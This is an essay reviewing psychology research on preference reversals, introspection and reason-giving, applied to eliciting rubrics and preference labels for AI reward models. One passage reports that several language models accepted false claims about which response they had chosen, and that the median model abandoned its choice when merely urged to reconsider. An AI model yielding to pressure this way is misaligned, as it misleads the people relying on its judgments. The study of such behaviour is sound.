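Psychologists have known for over fifty years that people can rank the same options differently when the question changes. *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments with 261 male students. The students chose between pairs of bets in which one bet had a higher chance of winning and the other a larger prize. An invented example is a 90% chance of $4 against a 30% chance of $12. Later, the students put a price on each bet separately, and those who had chosen the safer bet often put a higher price on the other one.

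Lichtenstein and Slovic attribute the reversal to how people set a price. They start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward for the bet's other features, so the price depends mostly on the prize. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. The researchers repeated the experiment with patrons of a Las Vegas casino and report the same kind of reversal in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*. Inexperience with gambling or with the stakes is therefore not a sufficient explanation.

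The effect extends beyond prices and bets. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, compared choosing with matching, in which a person fills in a missing value that would make two options equally good. An interviewer could tell the pharmacist that summary A runs to three pages and that B omits two minor side effects, then ask how short B would have to be to be as good as A. If she says two pages and B is only one page long, her answer implies that she prefers B. But she may well pick A when shown both summaries, because it is better on the criterion she considers most important.

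The prominence effect is that people give the most important feature more weight when choosing between options than when matching them. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes that this happens because choosing requires a reason to tell the options apart, which the most important feature supplies, while matching requires making the options equal, which draws attention to the trade-off between features. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* reports that people give the most important feature more weight in ratings than in matching, but less than in choices.

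Something similar happens with snack foods. In six datasets, people evaluated snacks one at a time and also chose between them. Statistical models that kept the importance of each attribute fixed across the two tasks failed to reproduce basic patterns in the choices, and models that let it vary did better.

A modest change in weights can reverse a verdict. In the earlier example, accuracy had a weight of 5, and summary B beat the more accurate summary A by 8.0 to 6.8. Suppose the pharmacist uses those weights when she rates summaries one at a time, but gives accuracy a weight of 9 when she chooses between two. A then wins by 10.8 to 10.4. An interviewer who only asked her to compare summaries would write a rubric with the higher weight. A judge model using that rubric to rate one summary at a time would then give accuracy more weight than she would in the same task.

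Many psychologists conclude from such results that people partly construct their preferences when someone asks for them, rather than looking up an answer they already had. In these experiments each option was better than the other in some respect, so people had to make a trade-off. A pharmacist choosing between two equally long summaries, one with a wrong dose, has no trade-off to make, so she has little to construct. But her answer would also reveal almost nothing about how much weight she gives each criterion. The comparisons that reveal the most about trade-offs are also the ones in which the form of the question matters most.

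### Answers without a preference behind them

Some answers may not reflect any preference. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Such answers came to be called non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative, or to avoid looking ignorant, though they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that the data used to train reward models contain many such answers.

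Ghafouri and colleagues place answers on a spectrum according to how much information each carries about what the person values. Non-attitudes carry none. Constructed preferences carry some, because they show which considerations mattered to the person at that moment. Genuine preferences carry the most, although even these can be more or less settled. The researchers also set aside measurement artifacts, such as a high score for a response that the person evidently didn't read.

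To place an answer on the spectrum, they propose that researchers repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or compare answers to different items that concern the same value. None of these checks tests for cycles, and the first three cannot detect a person who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the researchers meant "supportive".

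Ghafouri and colleagues tried the first check on PRISM, a dataset in which people talked to language models and scored the responses. They found 44 cases in which someone's scores for the same response from the same model to the same message differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and only one as a seemingly genuine but unsettled view.

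These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, since every case was selected for being inconsistent. The researchers also relied on their own opinion of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but their method made that outcome very likely. The matched messages could also have come at different points in different conversations. Someone might reasonably rate a polite greeting 100 at the start of a chat and 50 when it interrupts one.

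To check whether rewording a request changes a person's rating, Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms, a dataset by Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) in which 100 people each rated 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another request for much the same thing.

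The average ratings for those two requests also differed, by about 15 points. The wording alone could have caused this, or many people may have seen a real difference between the requests. A single researcher had decided which pairs were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of the requests. To test this, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each request and took a majority vote, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, rather than from all of them, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. These add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the effect of removing the less consistent annotators with the effect of removing the more consistent ones.

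Both figures should be interpreted cautiously, because nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice. Ghafouri and colleagues instead compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who rates a harmless question about privacy 10 and a dangerous one 90 would count as inconsistent, though they may be applying one criterion carefully. The more consistent half of participants also gave ratings 13 points higher on average. This may partly result from the measure, since a person's ratings can't vary much if they rate nearly everything in a serious theme close to 100.

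Li, Mire and colleagues had also built the dataset to contain many borderline requests. They aimed to take 64% of the requests from the middle three of 11 levels of harm, where the majority judgement can easily change. An ordinary set of requests would therefore probably show fewer reversals. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

### Missing preferences or hard cases

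Much of this has a less worrying explanation. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, even a person with definite criteria will judge inconsistently when two outputs are close in value. If two summaries differ in value by about 1.4, the formula predicts that a judge will pick the better one 80% of the time. If they differ by 0.2, she will pick the better one only 55% of the time, and her two verdicts on the same pair will agree about half the time, as they would if she had no preference.

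An interviewer can try to separate the explanations by making the two outputs differ more. Suppose the pharmacist wavers between a one-page summary and an otherwise identical one of a page and a half. The interviewer can stretch the longer one to three pages, then six. If the pharmacist now picks the short one every time, she prefers brevity and the first pair was too close. If she still wavers at six pages, brevity probably doesn't matter to her, or she has never formed a view on it. A rubric that has to predict her verdicts can give brevity a weight near zero in both cases, but one meant to record what she would endorse needs to distinguish them, because she might form a view if she had time to think about it.

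Hard cases seem to explain only some of the inconsistency in people's repeated verdicts. In the memory study, people repeated their slight preferences less often than their strong ones, as expected if the pairs were closer in value. But they also failed to repeat about a quarter of their strong preferences. Some of those may have been close calls that felt clear on the first day, and others may have been careless answers. Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the concern about carelessness by noting that PluriHarms excluded people who failed its attention checks, but someone could pass those checks and still skim a few of 150 requests.

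Valuing two options almost equally can't easily explain why a person's ranking reverses predictably when the question changes. If the students in the betting experiments had merely been unsure, they should have made the opposite error about as often, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher. The starting-point explanation predicts errors mainly in one direction. In a related experiment in *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's choices between texts, and people missed 91% of the swaps, though that result has more to do with self-knowledge.

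In a middle case, a person has two real considerations but attends to one at a time. One PRISM participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the participant may care about both. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if someone picks A in 75% of situations, training on that as a weak preference can be reasonable. An interviewer can do better by asking what would make a neutral answer evasive. The reply might reveal a condition that explains the apparent inconsistency and can be written into a rubric.

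### What more questions can average out

Asking more questions helps when the cause of the error changes from one question to the next. If each of the pharmacist's verdicts matches her settled preference 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, the majority of three verdicts matches it 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. She doesn't have to see the same pair five times, since different pairs that set accuracy against brevity also give evidence of how she weighs the two. More questions won't make her next verdict easier to predict, but the rubric may well serve the hospital better than her individual verdicts, because it leaves out her lapses.

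Checking the pharmacist's consistency would take longer than her ten-minute interview. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. At about a minute per pair, the repeats alone would take more than ten minutes. A developer can instead estimate typical consistency from a larger group and use a few repeats to notice if she is unusually inconsistent.

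Some errors that look systematic become random if the interviewer varies their cause. Suppose a person tends to pick whichever summary comes first. If summary A always comes first, she will keep choosing it, and the interviewer will record a preference she doesn't have. If the interviewer shuffles the order, the habit will favour A half the time and summary B the other half, so its effect averages out. Rewording the question works similarly, provided the wordings don't all favour the same answer.

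A thousand side-by-side comparisons would give a very precise estimate of the weights she uses in that format, but would not bring the estimate closer to the weights she uses when she rates one summary at a time. Mixing the two formats would produce an average that depends on how many questions of each kind the interviewer asked. The hospital plans to screen summaries one by one, so to predict her verdicts, it should ask her to rate them that way. If the two formats give different weights for accuracy, the interviewer can show her the conflict and ask which ranking she would stand by.

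More comparisons can't remove a cycle that comes from her rule, either. They would only make the interviewer more certain that she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. To describe her judgements, the interviewer would have to replace the weighted sum with her rule, which is to prefer the shorter summary unless it omits at least four more side effects than the longer one. Where she has no preference, her answers will settle at an even split, or at a pattern caused by something the interviewer failed to vary.

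## Whether people know how they judge

If the pharmacist judges summaries by layout but believes she judges them by accuracy, she could still pick the same one every time, so repeating the comparisons would not expose her mistake. Psychologists have disagreed for about fifty years over how much people know about the causes of their judgements.

### Reasons that people infer

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people usually do not observe what causes their judgements. When asked for a reason, they think of a plausible cause and report it. They feel as if they observed this cause, even though a stranger could have given the same answer.

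Their best-known evidence comes from a fake consumer survey. Fifty-two passers-by examined four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, yet people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked directly whether it might have had an effect, virtually everyone said no. The researchers suggest that shoppers may hold off on choosing the items they see first, which would favour the last pair.

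Nisbett and Wilson concede that a shopper might have suspected the truth and denied it to avoid looking silly. They also concede that a hidden influence may be only one of several causes, so the reason a person gives can be correct but incomplete. This may apply to another of their experiments, in which 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later did tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the share of target answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. When explaining their answers, the students almost never mentioned the pairs. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. But on these figures, about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway, and their explanations may well have been right.

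Their answers to a direct question are harder to defend. About a third said the pairs had probably influenced them, but these reports did not match the real influence. For some target words, nobody reported an influence, and for at least one, the number of people who reported an influence was more than twice the number the pairs had affected.

People also credit things that had no effect. In another experiment, students read an extract from a novel in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. If an interviewer asks the pharmacist whether a feature mattered, she may say yes because it sounds like something that would matter.

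In the most telling experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the file described her as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced each judgement. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how such facts would influence their own judgements. The table shows how closely the readers' reports correlated with the real effects and with the observers' guesses.

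| Judgement | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The readers correctly reported what had influenced their judgement of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate. On the other three judgements, the readers' reports had little or no relation to the real effects but still resembled the observers' guesses. Both groups seem to have relied on the same theory of how people make such judgements, which happens to be right for intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a correct report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

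These correlations are less decisive than they look, because each covers only five facts and compares averages across people. If attractiveness made one reader like the applicant more and another like her less, both might know this about themselves, but the averages would not show it. Nisbett and Wilson also say they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments cannot show how often people are wrong in general. Wilson later accepted that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

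The main exception Nisbett and Wilson found concerns people with professional training. In studies that Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed, clinical psychologists and stockbrokers said how much weight they gave each piece of information, and researchers compared the answers with weights estimated from their judgements. Every study that allowed this comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all also found some agreement. Nisbett and Wilson suspect that the professionals were remembering rules they had learned, and propose checking this by asking what weights a typical colleague would use. If the pharmacist's description of a typical pharmacist predicted her verdicts as well as her description of herself did, the interview would have recorded only her profession's standards. That might satisfy the hospital, unless she departs from those standards without knowing it.

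### What people remember of a judgement

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply to the stockings study, argues that sceptics confuse the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a shopper may know that she compared the four pairs, thought the last one felt smoothest and chose it, even if she doesn't know why it felt smoothest.

This defends the shopper but doesn't help an interviewer much, because a rubric without such a cause would miss something that changes the person's verdicts.

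Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, try to predict which reports will be reliable. People working on a task hold whatever they are attending to in short-term memory, so they can say it aloud at the time or remember some of it later. If asked about something they never attended to, they have no memory of it and must infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon explain the inaccurate reports in earlier experiments this way. To answer accurately, the shoppers would have had to report the influence of position, which they had presumably never thought about.

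On this account, some questions are much better than others. The pharmacist can answer "What are you looking at now?" by reporting something she is already attending to. To answer "How do you judge summaries?", she has to recall some cases, pick out what they had in common and turn it into a general description. Answering "Why did you pick that one?" may require her to know a cause she never noticed.

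How specific the answer is also matters. Ericsson and Simon give the example of people who say they solved a problem by setting subgoals. People could say this without remembering what they did, so the claim alone is weak evidence. If they immediately name a particular subgoal that fits the problem and the other evidence, they are probably remembering it. In the same way, "I looked for the liver reaction, couldn't find it in B and stopped reading" is much stronger evidence about the pharmacist than "I check for accuracy", and the interviewer can check whether B really omits the reaction.

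Practice makes it harder for people to report how they judge. Ericsson and Simon note that a mental process tends to become automatic when people repeat it many times, so they have few or no intermediate steps to report. Their point is about long experiments, but it should apply at least as much to years of professional work. A newly qualified pharmacist who looks up every dose can describe doing so. An experienced one may see at a glance that a dose is wrong and not mention the check, because she no longer experiences it as a step. Experts are therefore likely to omit some of the criteria that developers most want from them, though Ericsson and Simon's account does not measure how common such omissions are.

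An interviewer may be able to recover some of these steps by giving the expert cases that break her routine. If she rejects a summary within seconds, the interviewer can ask which line made her reject it, then show her a version with only that line changed.

She could also think aloud while she judges. Ericsson and Simon hold that this changes people's thinking only if they have to put into words something they would not otherwise attend to. Later experiments partly contradict this, since thinking aloud changed people's accuracy in two of four tasks, including choosing between gambles. It also generally slowed them down. Asking people afterwards was unreliable, because they forgot or made up a substantial part of their reports in all four tasks.

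### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues published an experiment in which people seemed to invent reasons for their choices. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then looked more closely at the chosen photograph and explained their choice. In some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed only 13% of these swaps at the time, and many explained their choice by describing the face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. People seem less prone to it when they already hold a view. Wu reports that people noticed a third to a half of the swaps when the questions concerned moral and political attitudes.

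Wu ran a version of this experiment on AI outputs. Fifty online participants each judged 20 pairs of responses, which were 50 to 500 characters long. After half of the choices, participants saw a new page with a single response labeled as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify choosing it. In four of these trials per person, the response shown was the one they had rejected.

Participants pointed out the swap in 18 of the 200 trials, so 91% went undetected. The 95% interval is 86% to 94%, but it treats the trials as independent. All 18 detections came from 11 people, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps, so the true uncertainty is larger.

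Wu then sorted the justifications by which response they described.

| Justification in a swapped trial | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the response on the page, which the person had rejected | 42 | 21% |
| Describes the response the person had really chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |
| Points out the swap | 18 | 9% |

One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. The page then swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate. Such cases were the minority. Among the undetected swaps with a traceable justification, 62% of the justifications described the response the person had chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. These people evidently remembered something about their choice, though perhaps only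 the text and not their reason for choosing it. Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checks.

A person can also have criteria and still fail to notice a swap. Suppose the pharmacist picks summary A because it mentions the liver reaction, and the page then shows her summary B as her choice. She rereads it and writes that it is clear and short. She did not choose B, but she does value plain language and brevity, so her justification still names two of her criteria. Checking whether such reasons predict the person's other choices would be a better test of whether they are genuine, but Wu did not do this.

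Participants may also have stayed silent for more ordinary reasons. The responses were short and unfamiliar, nothing depended on the choice, and most people would trust a page that tells them what they have just selected. Participants agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, barely better than chance, so many of the pairs may have been close or the participants careless. Nine people who had not pointed out any swaps during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of them may have noticed that something was wrong and decided not to mention it.

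Even so, the experiment shows that people can give a fluent reason for a verdict they never reached. Wu found that such justifications were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so an interviewer can't recognise them by how they look. An interviewer can also prompt one by mistake. If a language model mixes up A and B and asks the pharmacist why she preferred B, she may give reasons for preferring B even though she chose A.

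Some language models also accept false claims about what they chose. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases and the other six in 4% to 33%. Rereading their earlier reasoning helped some models reject the claim. When the first answer contained only a choice, four models accepted the false claim significantly more often, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 52%. When Wu instead correctly stated their choice but urged them to reconsider, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

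### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also looked at what would happen to a reward model if some of the recorded preferences were wrong. The Bradley–Terry formula shows why a developer might not notice. Suppose people prefer response A to B with probability $p$, and a share $s$ of the labels gets reversed at random. The training data then favour A with probability

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

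If $p$ is 0.9 and 30% of the labels are reversed, $p'$ is 0.66. A reward model that fits the data perfectly would still rank A above B, but the difference between their scores would shrink from 2.2 to 0.66. The order stays correct as long as fewer than half of the labels are reversed at random. Ranking accuracy measures only the order, so it hardly reflects the smaller difference in scores.

Wu tested two reward models using a public dataset of 160,800 training pairs. In the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered ranking accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5 points. The average difference in score between the better and the worse response fell much faster. In the smaller model it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and in the larger model it halved at about 33%.

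A smaller difference would be harmless if the order always stayed correct, but with limited training data, some pairs do end up in the wrong order. Wu used the reward models to select the best of up to 64 responses and had the model trained on the original labels score the selections. The more labels Wu had reversed, the less the selection helped. With half of them reversed, it did no better than a random pick, although the faulty reward model kept giving its own selections higher scores. This is unsurprising, because labels carry no information when a random half of them are reversed. Reversing the closest 30% of pairs was also very damaging, but this taught the model the wrong answer for every one of those pairs, which is much worse than random error.

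These results don't directly show how often real labels are wrong. The 91% figure is the share of swaps that participants in the human experiment didn't notice, and each swap came after the participant had clicked, so the recorded choice was still the one they had made. The paper is also a single-author preprint, and its human experiment had only 50 participants. Linking its two halves requires assuming that people who don't notice a swap also tend to click on responses they don't prefer.

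### Evidence that people know their weights

Much of the older research on self-knowledge assumed that everyone judges by a full weighted sum of attributes. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) also allowed for shortcuts. A person might decide by a single attribute, give every attribute they consider the same weight, or count the attributes on which each option is better, ignoring by how much. These shortcuts can be combined, making six possible methods including the full weighted sum. Only 40% of participants used the full weighted sum, so the older studies may have compared many people's reports with weights from a method they weren't using.

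The five studies had 1,144 participants, of whom 723 made choices and 421 observed. Each decider made 100 choices between two options with nine attributes. Two of the three groups of deciders chose between homes to rent, with attributes such as size and kitchen quality. The third chose between real films, with attributes such as plot and dialogue, and had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. In each trial, a table showed the attributes, and deciders had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing but didn't mention that they would have to report it.

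Afterwards, participants rated how much each attribute had mattered and said which of the shortcuts they had used. Morris and colleagues estimated each person's weights and method from the 100 choices and compared the estimates with these reports.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
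| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, for each person's three heaviest attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who reported their full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People who used a single attribute raise the average because their task was easy. Someone who chose homes only by size has a weight of 1 on size and 0 on the other eight attributes. The correlation is 1 if she reports exactly that and −0.125 if she names a different attribute. Such people made up about half of the deciders in the two studies of homes and 15% in the film study, and most of them named the right attribute. Leaving them out lowers the averages by only four or five points, so they don't explain the result. The correlations also stayed at 0.75, 0.80 and 0.51 without the attributes that people reported as having almost no weight, so people knew more than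 which attributes they had ignored.

The film study is probably the better guide to judging summaries, because "plain language" is more like "quality of the dialogue" than like the size of a home. A correlation of 0.57 means one set of weights accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. With that much agreement, the hospital would have a useful first draft of the pharmacist's weights, but it shouldn't treat the draft as final.

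Each observer watched all 100 choices of one decider and could earn a bonus for describing them accurately. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the deciders' 0.80 and 0.57, so the deciders passed the test Nisbett and Wilson had proposed. They might still have drawn on memories of earlier choices or on private theories about themselves instead of observing their thinking. Morris and colleagues doubt this, because people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, but they do not rule it out. The difference matters little to an interviewer, because either way the deciders knew something an attentive stranger could not work out.

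Experts had expected a much lower correlation. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher. On average, they also predicted that 36% of people would report the full method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

That share is more than twice what guessing would achieve, but most people still got some part of their method wrong. The pharmacist could similarly be right about how much accuracy matters to her and wrong about how she uses it to reach her verdict. The six methods did not include a veto, so the study can't show whether people know they have one.

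Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and no trait the researchers measured predicted it reliably. Questionnaires about self-insight didn't help either, so asking the pharmacist how well she knows herself would be a poor way to decide whether to trust her answers.

The sample may also make people in general seem better at reporting their weights than they are. The researchers excluded about a fifth of the deciders they had recruited, for reasons that included failing comprehension questions and giving incoherent answers about which attributes they liked or disliked. Everyone also reported their weights just after making 100 choices. An interviewer would like to ask for the weights to avoid collecting so many verdicts, but the study doesn't show whether people could report them as accurately without that practice.

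### From a given list to free text

The two bodies of research conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Morris and colleagues' participants saw the same nine attributes in every trial and again in the questionnaire. The shoppers had no such list, and few people would think of position as a feature of a pair of stockings. The questionnaire did not ask about position either, so a participant who tended to choose the option on the left would not have scored lower for failing to report it, although the researchers excluded people who chose the same side in more than 80% of trials. People may know fairly well how they weigh the features they consider, but little about influences that have never occurred to them.

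An interview about free text has to find the list as well as the weights. Summaries for patients don't come with a table that gives each one a mark for accuracy. The pharmacist forms an impression of how accurate a summary is, and other features can affect that impression. In the notation of the simple model, suppose that her impression of accuracy is

$$\tilde{c}_{\text{acc}}(x) = c_{\text{acc}}(x) + \lambda \, \ell(x)$$

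where $c_{\text{acc}}(x)$ is the summary's real accuracy, $\ell(x)$ is how neat its layout is, from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is how much a neat layout raises her impression. If accuracy has a weight of 5 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, layout has a hidden weight of $5 \times 0.2 = 1$. Between two summaries that differ only in layout, she would pick the neater one 73% of the time. She could say in all honesty that accuracy matters most to her and layout not at all. Her report of how she weighs her impressions would be correct, as in Morris and colleagues' study, but she would be wrong about what produced them.

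In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, one impression affected others in this way. Students watched one of two interviews with a teacher who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one and cold and rigid in the other. Most of those who saw the warm version found his accent, looks and mannerisms attractive, and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group said these features had made them like him less, but in fact his coldness had made them dislike the features. The link Chen and colleagues found between length and perceived factuality may have a similar explanation.

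The interviewer could offer the pharmacist a list of possible criteria. This would be closer to Morris and colleagues' study, in which participants rated attributes and strategies that the researchers had already described. People can plausibly recognise a criterion they would not have thought to name, especially if it has become automatic. The study is consistent with this but does not test it. Participants also wrote an account in their own words, but the paper doesn't analyse those accounts, so we can't tell how much the descriptions helped.

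A list of criteria can also include some that the person doesn't use. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to hold at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. After several minutes the experimenter casually set a cord in motion, and people typically found the answer within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third credited his hint. Some participants had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint. All of them said that this hint had helped them and that the swinging cord had not.

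The pharmacist might likewise accept "cites its sources" from a list because it sounds like something a careful pharmacist would look for. The interviewer can check for this by including a few criteria that could not have affected her verdicts, such as a feature that every summary in her pile shares. If she says those mattered too, the interviewer has reason to doubt her other answers.

### When reports are likely to be accurate

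Nisbett and Wilson expect people to correctly identify the cause of a judgement when it comes easily to mind, sounds like a plausible reason, and has few plausible rivals. A wrong dose meets these conditions if the pharmacist notices it, but the order in which she read the summaries does not, because it seems an absurd reason to prefer one. The interviewer will learn more about such influences by varying them than by asking her.

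People find it harder to report omissions, because missing information tends to be less noticeable than information that is present. Suppose a pharmacist distrusts a summary because it omits how many patients had each side effect. She may blame her distrust on the chatty tone. An interviewer could show her the same summary with the numbers added, or ask what she had expected to find in it.

The interviewer should also ask about each summary right after the verdict, when the pharmacist may still remember which passages she looked at. An hour later, she is more likely to fall back on what pharmacists generally say about good summaries. Morris and colleagues' participants did well even though they reported only after their last choice, perhaps because the same nine labelled attributes came up every time and they didn't have to remember any particular choice. Summaries of different drug trials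 don't repeat in this way.

People may also know how they judge but be reluctant to admit it. Morris and colleagues raise this possibility for choices affected by social biases, but it could also apply to a professional who has skipped a check. A pharmacist who had no time to check the figures in an AI-written summary may not want to say so, and she can easily say yes to "Do you judge by accuracy?" It is harder to answer "Which figures did you check in this summary?" without remembering what she checked, and the interviewer can compare her answer with the summary.

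## How questions and examples change the criteria

When an interviewer asks the pharmacist why she rejected a summary, she has to put her reaction into words, and she may then judge the next summary partly by the reason she gave. The interviewer can also suggest a criterion that she adopts because it sounds sensible, and the summaries she reads can change what she expects of a summary. The rubric will then contain criteria that the interview helped to create.

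How much it matters that questions change a person's criteria depends on what the rubric is for. A question that makes them think harder may improve a rubric meant to state what they would endorse. But if the rubric has to predict their verdicts next month, when nobody is questioning them, a change that lasts only as long as the interview introduces error.

### Giving reasons

*Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991) compared 49 college students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, each student tasted five jams that experts had rated from good to bad. Before rating the jams, half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the others explained why they had chosen their university major. The ranking of the jams correlated 0.55 with the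 experts' ranking among students who wrote about their major, but only 0.11 among those who wrote about the jams.

In a second study, 243 students considered which college courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others had to evaluate every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. *Does unconscious thought outperform conscious thought on complex decisions?* (2009) reports that the students who did neither were also more likely to remember the important information about the courses.

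Wilson and Schooler give a different explanation for each of the two effects. Giving reasons can draw people's attention to criteria that are a poor basis for the choice. Evaluating many attributes makes their judgements more moderate, so they see less difference between the options. If an interviewer asked the pharmacist to score each summary on twelve criteria before she gave a verdict, good and bad summaries might therefore look more alike to her.

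Agreement with experts is a questionable test of a preference, since a student who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake. *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993) therefore tested whether people stayed happy with their own choices. Forty-three female students looked at five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones. About half wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters and picked one to take home. A researcher phoned them an average of 25 days later to ask whether they still had their poster, had hung it up and liked it.

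| | Wrote about studies | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Average liking for the art posters (1 to 9) | 7.05 | 6.05 |
| Average liking for the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.88 | 5.46 |
| Chose an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction (average of all participants = 0) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

Giving reasons shrank the difference in liking between the two kinds of poster from about 3.2 points to 0.6. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the plausible reasons Nisbett and Wilson described can change people's opinions, because the features that are easiest to put into words may not be the ones that mattered. Someone may love a Monet at first sight but find it easiest to say that some of the colours are unpleasant and that a haystack is a dull subject. She may then adopt the more negative opinion her reasons imply.

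In the notation of the simple model, this explanation amounts to a temporary change in weights:

$$w_i' = (1-\rho)\,w_i + \rho\,r_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the person's usual weight for criterion $i$, $r_i$ is its weight in the reasons she has just given, and $\rho$ is how far those reasons replace her usual weights. Suppose the pharmacist cares most about reassurance, meaning whether a frightened patient would keep reading, but finds it hard to put into words. Her usual weights are 5 for reassurance and 2 for brevity. When she explains a verdict, she talks mostly about length, so the weights in her reasons are 1 for reassurance and 6 for brevity. If $\rho$ is 0.5, her weights become 3 for reassurance and 4 for brevity.

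Summary A scores 0.9 on reassurance and 0.3 on brevity, and summary B scores 0.5 and 0.9. With her usual weights, A totals 5.1 and B totals 4.3, and she picks A 69% of the time. After she has given reasons, A totals 3.9 and B totals 5.1, and she picks A only 23% of the time. If her usual weights return after a few days, a rubric based on the interview will wrongly predict that she prefers B.

The poster study offers some evidence that the usual weights return. Just before choosing, the students who had given reasons liked their favourite about as much as the other students liked theirs, but they were less satisfied when the researcher phoned weeks later. A switch to humorous posters can't fully explain this drop, because students who gave reasons and still took an art poster were also less satisfied than those who took one without giving reasons (−0.10 against 0.23). These groups were small,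 and the students' own choices determined who was in them.

The MIT Press Reader raises two objections to the jam study. The students' ratings closely matched the reasons they gave, so they may simply have wanted to look consistent. Most of them also tasted all five jams before explaining any of their ratings, and may have forgotten how the first ones tasted. In an early version of the study, five students gave reasons after each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, though five people are too few to show much.

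Both objections are weaker against the poster study. The students had the posters in front of them while they wrote their reasons. The researchers told them that nobody would collect these reasons, and the experimenter later dropped the pages in a bin. The students put their ratings in a covered box and took a poster while alone in the room. They could still have wanted to seem consistent to themselves, but they had little reason to impress anyone.

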